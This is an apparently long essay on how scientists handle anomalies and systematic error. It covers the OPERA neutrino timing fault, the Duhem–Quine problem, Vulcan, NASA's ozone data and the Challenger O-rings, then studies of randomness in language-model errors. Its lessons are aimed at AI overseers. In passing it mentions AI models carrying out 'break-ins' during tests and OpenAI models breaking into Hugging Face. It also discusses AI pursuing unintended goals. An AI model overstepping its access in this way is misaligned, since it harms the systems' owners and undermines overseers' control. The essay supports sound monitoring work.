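OPERA was a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in central Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam made 730 km away at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011 the team announced that the neutrinos were arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) based this on 16,111 neutrinos in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*. They gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds for errors in the equipment. The effect was six times the combined uncertainty, so chance was not a serious explanation. But the systematic uncertainty covered only the equipment errors the team knew about.

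There was already evidence against the result. In 1987, neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away reached detectors a few hours before its light arrived. At the speed OPERA had measured, about 25 parts in a million faster than light, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But the supernova neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so a theorist who wanted to keep the result could suppose that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

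The team might have matched neutrinos to the beam incorrectly. Each burst of protons at CERN lasted 10.5 microseconds, and nobody could tell when during the burst a given neutrino had set out, so the team compared the overall pattern of arrivals with the pattern of the bursts. In the autumn CERN removed this difficulty by sending pulses only three nanoseconds long. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, about 20 neutrinos from the new pulses gave the same result. This ruled out the matching as the source of error, but the new neutrinos were timed with the same clock and cable, so any fault in those would have remained. The same problem arises when a team reruns its own test and sees the deleted folder again, because any fault in the test is repeated too.

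The clock underground received its time signal through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The team had measured the delay in this fibre in 2006 and 2007 and corrected for it ever since. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. Adam and colleagues traced the change to a connector that was not fully screwed in. Less light reached the receiver, so it took longer to register each pulse. The clock therefore ran late and recorded the neutrinos' arrival times as too early. Reconnecting the fibre properly brought the delay back to within two nanoseconds of its 2006 value. The team also found that the clock ran slightly fast within each 0.6-second cycle, which made neutrinos look late by up to 74 nanoseconds. With both corrections, the early arrival shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4.

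Finding the connector loose in December 2011 did not show how long it had been loose. That could be checked with muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, because some of them travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) compared the two detectors' times for 306 of these muons, recorded since 2007. The interval between the two times jumped by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, so the fault had lasted through all three years of neutrino data. The comparison did not involve CERN's beam or the distance to Geneva.

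ICARUS, a third detector in the laboratory, had its own timing system. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported in March that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had travelled no faster than light. Because their timing was independent of OPERA's, these seven were better evidence than OPERA's 16,111. By June four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had measured speeds consistent with that of light.

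### Which assumption to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906. A theory T predicts an observation O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ. If O fails to appear, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ must be false, but we can't deduce which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our knowledge, which he thought is tested against experience "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman 2019). Philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

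For Uranus and Mercury, T was Newton's theory, and the auxiliaries included the accuracy of the observations, the masses of the known planets and the absence of unknown ones. For OPERA, T was relativity, and the many auxiliaries concerned distances, clocks and delays.

Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate this logical problem from the one scientists face in practice. Scientists usually know more than just that one of their assumptions is false, and what they know can justify suspecting some assumptions more than others. OPERA's team had measured the distance in 2010 but last measured the fibre delay in 2007, a year before the fault appeared. The age of the delay measurement was a reason to repeat it early. An overseer can likewise list the assumptions behind a test of an AI system and note when somebody last checked each one.

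### Kuhn and Lakatos on living with anomalies

Someone who gave up a theory at its first failed prediction would have abandoned Newton's over the orbit of Uranus, about 25 years before Galle found Neptune. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) makes this point against Karl Popper, who had described the proposal of Neptune as an attempt to protect Newton's theory from refutation.

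Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, argued in 1962 that scientists are right not to behave like this. In what he called *normal science*, researchers take the main theory for granted and treat anomalies as puzzles to solve within it. One of his examples was the Moon, whose orbit turned about twice as fast as Newton's theory seemed to predict. Alexis Clairaut showed around 1750 that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. For Kuhn, a crisis begins only when the best people in the field have long failed to resolve an anomaly, or when it calls something fundamental into question, and he gave no formula for deciding when that has happened.

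His account describes astronomers' conduct well. They treated Mercury's excess precession as an unsolved problem for more than fifty years without abandoning Newton's theory. The account fits the eventual solution less well, since Einstein was trying to make gravity compatible with his earlier theory of relativity and used Mercury as a check. It would not have helped Le Verrier either, because he would still have looked for an unseen planet in both cases, correctly for Uranus and wrongly for Mercury.

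The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a *hard core*, such as Newton's laws, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions that scientists may change to save it. He called such a repair *progressive* if it predicts something new and observers then confirm at least some of the prediction, and *degenerating* if it only accommodates what they already know. Proposing Neptune was progressive, because it let Le Verrier tell Galle where to look. Blaming the loose connector was progressive too, because it implied a jump of the same size in the muon data, which nobody had used to find the fault. When someone blames an odd result on the test setup, overseers can apply the same test by asking what else the fault should have affected.

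The Vulcan hypothesis looked progressive in 1860 because it made a definite prediction and a sighting seemed to confirm it. It became a degenerating repair only over decades, as the predicted crossings failed to appear. Lakatos accepted that a programme in decline can recover, and Paul Feyerabend replied that, in that case, it is never wrong to wait a little longer. According to Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Lakatos also conceded that any hard core can be defended progressively by blaming suitable auxiliary hypotheses. His test is therefore most useful for judging a repair after others have had time to check its predictions.

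### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayes' rule offers a way to divide the blame immediately. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, worked through a case in which the Moon was gradually speeding up more than Newton's theory could explain. The auxiliary assumption was that neither tidal friction nor anything else was slowing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 90% and the auxiliary 60%. He assigned only 2% of the rival theories' combined probability to ones that could explain the effect unaided. After the observation, the theory's probability was still 89.7%, while the auxiliary's had dropped to 0.3%. Tidal friction was indeed the main cause.

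We can apply the same illustrative numbers to Mercury, where the auxiliary assumption is that there is no unseen matter near the Sun. If there is such matter, we can choose its amount and position to fit the excess under any theory, so both rows with unseen matter get a likelihood of 1. The last column adds a search that finds nothing but would have found the matter 999 times in 1,000 if it existed.

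| Possibility | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the excess | Probability after the failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, unseen matter | 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36 | 89.7% | 22.5% |
| Newton wrong, unseen matter | 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Newton wrong, no unseen matter | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0012 | 0.3% | 75.0% |
| Newton right, no unseen matter | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0% | 0% |

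In 1860, an astronomer with these priors would wrongly have been 99.7% sure that unseen matter explained Mercury's anomaly. Confidence in Newton's theory would have fallen much only after very thorough searches had failed. Even a failed search that had a 99% chance of finding the matter, if it existed, would have left the theory with a 69% probability of being right.

Dorling found that the priors mattered less than he had first thought. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the auxiliary still falls to 6.7%, while the theory falls only to 56%. The theory is protected by the 2%, which reflects the lack of rivals that could do better. But the 2% is a guess about theories that mostly do not exist yet. If the astronomer had made it 0.02%, Newton's theory would have kept a probability of 87% even after the very thorough search. Nobody had thought of general relativity in 1860,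 so an estimate of how much to allow for it could hardly have been more than a hunch.

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler rule in 2001. Suppose the observation affects the theory and the auxiliary only by showing that they cannot both be true, and that their priors are independent. The theory's new probability is then

P(T)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T)P(A))

and swapping T and A gives the auxiliary's. With 0.9 and 0.6, the theory drops to 78% and the auxiliary to 13%, so the less probable assumption takes more of the blame. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the simplification behind the rule is much stronger than it looks. An observation usually carries more information than the bare fact that something is wrong. Mercury's excess had a definite size, which mattered a great deal once Einstein could calculate it.

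Strevens's rule does well on OPERA. If a physicist was 99.99% sure of relativity and 95% sure of the timing system, then after the neutrinos appear to arrive early, the physicist should be 99.8% sure of relativity and 0.2% sure of the timing system. Most physicists reasoned roughly like this, and CERN's research director later said that they had all expected the outcome "deep down". But the calculation can't be used to identify the loose connector, because it treats the whole timing system as one assumption. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo argues that such calculations do not solve Duhem's problem, and that scientists solve it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Hartmann (2024), who is much friendlier to Bayesian methods, also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

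Mayo is right about what settled the three cases: a telescope observation in Berlin, decades of failed searches for a planet near the Sun, and a new measurement of an optical fibre. The probabilities still help us decide what to test first and judge how thorough a failed search must be before it counts against a trusted theory.

### What astronomers could have known in 1860

Looking for a planet near the Sun was a sensible decision in 1860. Astronomers had found Neptune by the same reasoning fourteen years earlier. They had barely begun the searches that would count against the new planet, so nobody could yet have known that there was no unseen matter near the Sun.

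Le Verrier's announcement that Lescarbault had found Vulcan was harder to justify, and the evidence against it was available at the time. By modern figures, a single planet on the orbit Le Verrier calculated would need about three times Mercury's mass to produce the excess precession. Lescarbault's dot had 1/17 of Mercury's mass, about a fiftieth of what was needed. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) records that Le Verrier knew the dot was too light, but he went on believing in Vulcan. He had also pointed out in 1859 that a planet heavy enough to explain the excess should have been bright enough to see during a total eclipse. Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer in Brazil, reported that he had been watching the Sun at the same time as Lescarbault, with a more powerful telescope, and had seen no dot.

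So an astronomer in 1860 could have said that the excess was real, that unseen matter was the best available guess, and that Lescarbault's object, Vulcan, was too small to explain it even if it existed. Argon, by contrast, was present in the air in about the amount that Rayleigh's weights required. An overseer who finds a bug in a test should likewise check whether it is big enough to account for the behaviour, because a real bug may explain only a small part of it.

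Astronomers spent many hours at the telescope pursuing the wrong explanation, but it did little damage because they kept the excess on record as unexplained and went on measuring it. Einstein could therefore check his calculation against Newcomb's improved figure in 1915. If astronomers had treated the excess as explained in 1860, he would have had a less accurate figure to test his theory against, or none.

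### Publishing an unexplained result

OPERA's physicists disagreed about whether to announce their result. Physics World reported at the time that several of the 30 group leaders in the 160-strong team wanted more tests first. Yale Scientific describes a vote that the supporters of publication won, and quotes one member, Laura Patrizii, who was "almost sure it was wrong". Physics World reported that about four senior members took their names off the paper, but still described presenting the result to other physicists as the appropriate next step. The team had spent months looking for a fault without finding one. It offered no new physics to explain the result and asked for independent measurements.

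Withholding the result might not have worked, since a team of 160 people has trouble keeping a secret. APS's *Community Weighs Pros and Cons of Physics by Press Conference* describes how leaks and rumours push laboratories to announce results first. Publication also brought in outside help, including the short pulses from CERN that ICARUS used for its measurement.

On the other side, the physicist Strassler reported that many of his colleagues felt from the beginning that OPERA should have been more patient and checked more. The way the fault was found supports them, because OPERA's own team found it by repeating a measurement they had already made twice, which they could have done without a press release. The announcement also had personal consequences for the team's leaders. In March 2012, after the team had confirmed both faults, 55% of those voting backed a motion of no confidence in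 them, Physics World reported. That was short of the 67% needed, but the leaders resigned anyway, as Reich describes in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*.

In the 1970s, the physicist Richard Holt ran an experiment that seemed to contradict quantum mechanics, and he did not publish the result. In Dorling's reconstruction, which uses invented but plausible numbers, the result should have made Holt more confident that quantum mechanics was wrong, but also cut his confidence in his own apparatus from 80% to 69%. John Clauser examined Holt's equipment, found nothing wrong and got the same result with it. He then ran the experiment on his own equipment and got results that agreed with quantum mechanics. Although nobody had identified a fault in Holt's apparatus, Clauser's independent experiment persuaded both men that there was one.

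OPERA could have tried something similar before September 2011. LVD was in the same laboratory, and the two detectors had already recorded most of the muons later used to date the fault. A private comparison would have taken a few people some weeks. If it had found no fault, the case for going public would have been much stronger.

The physicists had good reason to look for a fault in their experiment, because relativity was so well supported. A company testing its own AI model may be too ready to find a fault in the test, as Anthropic was when it first blamed a test environment for its models' break-ins. That gives the company even more reason to let someone with a separate setup and no stake in the answer run the comparison.

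## The ozone hole and the Challenger O-rings: anomalies recorded but acted on late

OPERA's physicists could not explain their anomaly, but they did not ignore it. In two cases at NASA, the US space agency, people recorded an anomaly and acted on it late. In October 1983 a NASA satellite measured a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica, but NASA did not present the finding publicly until August 1985. From 1981 onwards, engineers kept finding burnt rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttles continued to fly until a seal failed in January 1986, destroying Challenger and killing its crew of seven.

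### Flagged, not deleted

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. In the early 1980s scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, to reduce total ozone by about 1% a decade. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a far larger loss. Their ground instrument at Halley, in Antarctica, showed that October ozone had gradually fallen, to below 200 units in 1983.

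NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not found the hole first. The popular answer is that its software discarded the low readings. According to a Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text, *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA's scientists told the computer to ignore anything outside the expected range. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recalls a version in which robust statistics were to blame.

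Pukelsheim, a statistician, asked NASA about the popular story and printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of its ozone processing team. The satellite made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad. The software flagged any reading below 180 units as possibly wrong, but kept it. Before 1983 nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low. McPeters traced the story to a colleague who had answered a television interviewer's question incorrectly.

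Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add a technical reason for the flag. The software calculated ozone from measurements of ultraviolet light using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered ozone totals from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

The processing ran about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 data only in the summer of 1984. The number of flags jumped. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but found no malfunction. They then compared its data with readings from the South Pole station, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's readings were wrong because somebody had taken them at the wrong wavelengths. Fresh readings in October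 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference to be held in Prague the following August.

The records support NASA's account that it flagged the readings and kept them. NASA later published maps made from the same data, which it could not have done if the software had deleted the readings. Gavin Schmidt posted the December 1984 summary with his article *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). It shows that the team was treating the low values as a discovery five months before the British paper appeared.

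There is less evidence about the summer of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days, but this is NASA scientists' own later account. Farman remembered it differently in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, saying that about 70% of that October's data carried flags and "no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA had not deleted the data and knew of the low values by about January 1985.

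The 180-unit limit explains little of the delay. The processing backlog took up about eight of the 22 months between October 1983 and the Prague conference. Waiting for a trustworthy ground reading took about four more, and waiting for the conference took most of the rest.

### A check that gave the expected answer

NASA's team were right to look for an independent measurement. But they investigated the satellite because its readings were surprising, whereas the South Pole readings looked normal and came from a station they trusted. A fault that produces the expected answer is hard to notice. If an overseer's second test finds nothing odd, it is worth checking that the test could have detected the odd behaviour, for example by running it on a case where the behaviour is known to occur.

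Better checks existed, but the people who had them were not in touch with the satellite team. Halley did not send its data to the international archive. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the ozone instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed it on to the team that did. At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station. According to another reader of Schmidt's article, people at the conference told him to check his calibration.

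Each group had to consider that its own instrument might be broken. Comparing the three sets of readings would have shown that this was very unlikely, because a fault in the satellite could not affect an instrument on the ground. Schmidt therefore blames poor communication more than overconfidence in software. He thinks the delay made little difference to the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, because one of the other groups would soon have reported the hole.

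### How burnt seals became acceptable

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. A primary rubber O-ring and a backup sealed each joint between segments, with putty to shield them from the hot gas inside. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident in 1986, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings. But it sometimes ate into a ring, which engineers called erosion, or rushed past one that had not yet sealed, which they called blow-by.

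In a pressure test in 1977, before the shuttle had flown, the joint's metal parts bent away from each other when they should have pressed together. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and the two sides still disagreed when Challenger launched.

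The table shows four of the occasions on which engineers found damage and NASA continued to fly.

| Flight | Damage | Reason for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep in one primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty. Nobody raised the damage at the next flight's review. |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed. |
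| January 1985 | Gas past the primary rings in several joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable. The top-level review cited the short exposure and the backup rings. |
| April 1985 | Erosion of 0.171 inches in a primary ring in a nozzle joint, which never sealed, and 0.032 inches in its backup | NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure. |

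Each reason was plausible, but together they moved the standard from no contact with hot gas to erosion within a calculated limit. The margin between that limit and the laboratory test was only about 5%. In early 1985 the reviewers also relied on the backup rings, although NASA had officially stopped counting on them in December 1982, after tests had shown that the joint could open too far for the backup ring to seal.

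The O-ring damage found in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, that if the calculation was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and that a leak test at higher pressure would find any ring that could not.

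But the stronger leak test also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through to the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% at 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200.

In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, so each flight needed a justification until somebody solved the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because NASA took each safe return as a sign that the next flight would be less risky.

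### Leaving out the undamaged flights

The January 1985 flight had been the coldest so far, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C) at launch. The forecast for Challenger's launch a year later was 31°F (−1°C). In a teleconference the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA asked Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

One argument against the engineers was that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. According to the Presidential Commission, the managers compared temperatures for only the flights with damage. Seven flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures cover most of the range in which the shuttle had flown, so they seem to show that damage could happen at any temperature.

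The picture changes when the undamaged flights are included. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights whose boosters engineers could inspect.

| Ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The Commission counts 20 warm flights instead of 19, apparently because it includes one whose boosters sank. Only four flights were cold, and all of them had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the seven damaged flights including the four coldest would be 1 in 253. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the results.

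The higher leak-test pressure could also have explained the damage on the four cold flights, since all of them came after NASA had raised it to 200 pounds in the joints between segments. But in the Commission's flight list, among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones. Pressure therefore cannot explain the whole difference between cold and warm flights.

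The plot of damaged flights seemed reassuring largely because of a single warm flight, at 75°F. Cherry points out in *Challenger* that if that flight had had one damaged ring instead of two, even this plot might have suggested the right answer.

An overseer who reads only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged can make the same mistake. Suppose half of the sessions in which a model deleted files were long ones. That suggests no link between length and deletion if half of all sessions are long, but a strong link if only 5% are. To tell which is the case, the overseer also needs a sample of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

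### The estimate for 31°F

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what NASA could have predicted from the same 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. With p as the probability of damage to a given primary ring and t as its temperature in °F, the equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

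Each flight had six primary rings in the joints between segments, and the model treats them as independent. Fitting it to the flights in Simonoff's list gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. The probability of damage to each ring is about 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. At 31°F, the forecast temperature, the expected damage is about five of the six rings.

The estimate for 31°F is very uncertain because that temperature is 22 degrees below that of the coldest flight. A standard 90% interval runs from about 24% to 98%, and it assumes the equation still holds at 31°F. The result also depends on what counts as damage. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* counts only erosion, which leaves out the 75°F flight, and puts the probability at 95%, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring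 Failure Data* notes that published versions of the data differ, probably because they count slightly different things.

Damage to a primary ring would not necessarily destroy the shuttle, because the backup ring might hold. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. No backup ring had yet failed in flight, so any such estimate requires a guess about how often backup rings would fail. The National Research Council therefore left that failure rate open. If a backup ring that had started to erode failed one time in four, the Council's 90% interval for the probability of a catastrophe at 31°F would run from 1% to 12%.

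Even with this much uncertainty, it made sense to wait for warmer weather. A delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives and a shuttle, so the threshold C/L was very low. NASA only needed to know that waiting would probably reduce the risk substantially, whether that risk was 1% or 13%.

### What the engineers could have known that night

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' charts. They had sent NASA 13 charts, none of which plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all flights. Tufte drew the missing plot and argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

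Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn it. Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had argued against the launch, so he had a personal stake in the answer. According to their paper, the engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two of the damaged flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 but received nothing.

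They also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong thing. His plot combined all kinds of damage into one score, while the engineers mainly feared blow-by (hot gas leaking past a ring), since a cold ring might not seal at all. On the 53°F flight, the grease behind two primary rings was jet black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. On the 75°F flight, it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees. Thiokol had tested a ring by squeezing it between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

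Some evidence pointed the other way, since rings had held in four ground firings at calculated temperatures of 47 to 50°F. The engineers argued against launching so far outside the temperature range of previous flights, but did not claim to have proved that cold caused blow-by.

Accounts differ on what people compared during the teleconference. In the introduction that Cherry reprints, Dalal and his colleagues write that a plot of all seven damaged flights was important. But Tufte agrees with Robison and colleagues that the charts gave temperatures for only two earlier flights, so it seems more likely that the argument was based on those two. The mistake would have been the same either way, because both comparisons left out the undamaged flights.

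Robison and colleagues make a good case that Tufte was unfair to the engineers about the night of the teleconference, but they are less convincing in defence of NASA and Thiokol over the preceding year. Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made blow-by more likely. Somebody could then have looked up the weather for each launch and calculated the ring temperatures. This would have taken some work but no new experiments. By the time of the teleconference, the engineers had only a few hours.

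### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why well-trained people had accepted the damage for so long. She called the process the *normalization of deviance*. By deviance she meant a departure from what the design was supposed to do, which the people involved gradually came to regard as normal. She found the same sequence repeated through the shuttle's history. After the February 1984 flight, for example, it went as follows:

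1. Engineers found a sign of danger, in this case erosion in two joints.
2. They officially acknowledged it by filing a problem report.
3. They studied the damage and calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inches.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk of some erosion on the next flight.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the erosion became part of the experience against which reviewers judged later damage.

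Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Waiving a safety requirement, for example, was a formal procedure with its own review and signatures. The rules also worked against the engineers on the night before the launch, because NASA expected numerical evidence for a technical objection and gave little weight to the colour of the soot.

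She also argued that the warnings look clear only because we know the outcome. At the time they were mixed, since flights with little or no damage followed flights with more. Some were weak, such as the damage in January 1985, which came after a cold spell that people considered exceptional. Others had become routine, because by late 1985 engineers expected some erosion on almost every flight.

The Presidential Commission's report contains evidence against the claim that people followed the rules. Marshall entered other anomalies in its problem-tracking system but not the 1981 erosion. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but managers there apparently never heard about the July 1985 constraint. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote to his project director, Allan McDonald, proposing to close the O-ring problem in the records, although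 nobody had fixed it. McDonald forwarded the proposal to Marshall. When the Commission asked Russell why he had made it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it," and said that the request had originally come from Marshall. Vaughan's account explains how the engineers came to accept the damage better than it explains why senior managers heard so little about it.

Her point about hindsight is stronger. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. These are different accusations, and hindsight makes it easy to confuse them. Michael Weeks, who approved the 1983 waiver for the joint at NASA headquarters, told the Commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

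Investigators start with the part that failed and search its history for warnings. To judge how alarming the O-ring reports should have looked in 1985, they would also need the reports on parts that worried people more but never failed. Without those reports, they are looking only at the case with damage, much as the managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage.

It is fairer to judge the managers by their own predictions than by hindsight. Thiokol had said that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but in June 1985 its staff measured 0.171 inches. That measurement was enough to show, before the Challenger accident, that the calculation had missed something important.

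### A fixed limit and a moving one

NASA's ozone software compared every reading with a fixed limit, so a sudden change was easy to see as a sharp rise in the number of flags. Somebody still had to look at that number. A filter like this is much safer than the old practice of discarding outliers if it keeps the rejected data and reports how much it has rejected. Farman thought NASA had forgotten to write a monthly message giving the share of flagged readings, though it would have taken almost no effort.

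A fixed limit can also miss a gradual change. October ozone at Halley had been falling for years before 1983, but the satellite's readings over Antarctica raised no alarm until they fell below 180 units. To catch a slow decline, an overseer has to compare each year with the first, as well as check single readings against a limit.

Reviewers examined the O-ring damage repeatedly, and each examination changed what they would accept next time. Mulloy told the Commission that they asked whether new damage was "within our experience base". That base included all the earlier damage, so every flight that came back made it easier for the next one to pass. If overseers come to expect damage they haven't explained, they stop treating it as an anomaly even though the danger remains.

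The engineers already had the damaged rings, so better data handling would not have solved this problem. Keeping the original requirement that no hot gas reach the rings would have helped, as would reporting every departure from it to the people who approved launches. NASA could also have written down in advance how much damage would ground the shuttle. Overseers of AI systems can do the same with a monitor's alerts by deciding, before the alerts become familiar, what would make them stop. This precaution also bears on the alerts at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face.

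## Experiments separating random from systematic error in language models

Researchers can give a language model the same task hundreds of times and see whether it fails in the same way each time, whereas NASA's engineers could not repeat any of the 23 shuttle flights they had to study. Several teams ran such repeated tests in 2025 and 2026 to find out how much of a model's error is random.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

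A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Picking a token this way is called *sampling*. The *random seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed and the same probabilities lead to the same picks.

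A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model is 90% likely to begin with a refusal and 10% likely to begin by agreeing. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of agreeing falls to about 1%, and at 2 it rises to 25%. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token. One different token can change the rest of an answer, because the probabilities for each token depend on the tokens before it.

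Even at temperature 0, a model's answers often vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of 0.1 plus 10²⁰, minus 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, though doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order of additions inside a model can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. A tester may therefore get a different answer because other people are using the same server. Outside testers also can't always lower the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature the user sets.

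### Bias and variance

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions and get about 90 right. When they retake it, the first model misses a new random set of about ten questions, while the second misses the same ones as before. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error *bias* and the part that changes from one try to the next *variance*.

Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let q be the share of tries on which a model gets a question right. Its average squared error on that question is 1 − q, which splits into two parts:

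1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For the first model, q is 0.9 on every question, so 0.01 of its 0.10 error comes from bias and 0.09 from variance. For the second model, q is 0 on ten questions and 1 on the others, so all its error comes from bias.

Taking the majority of repeated answers helps only the first model, because the second gets the same ten questions wrong every time. With three answers per question, the first model's error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with eleven it falls to about 0.03%.

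### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how more capable AI systems are likely to fail. Such a system might competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend, as many people worry, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The study, which came out of a research programme at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, treats bias as a sign of the first kind of failure and variance as a sign of the second.

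Its main measure is *error-incoherence*, the variance summed over all questions and divided by the total error. A score of 0 means a model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score near 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent. The score does not measure how many mistakes the model makes.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025 and well behind today's best. They also trained their own small models for the last task in the table. On the other tasks, they ran each question at least 30 times.

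| Task | What the models did | What could vary |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The answer, or the probability given to each option |
| SWE-bench | Fixed faults in real software | Which automatic tests the repaired code passed |
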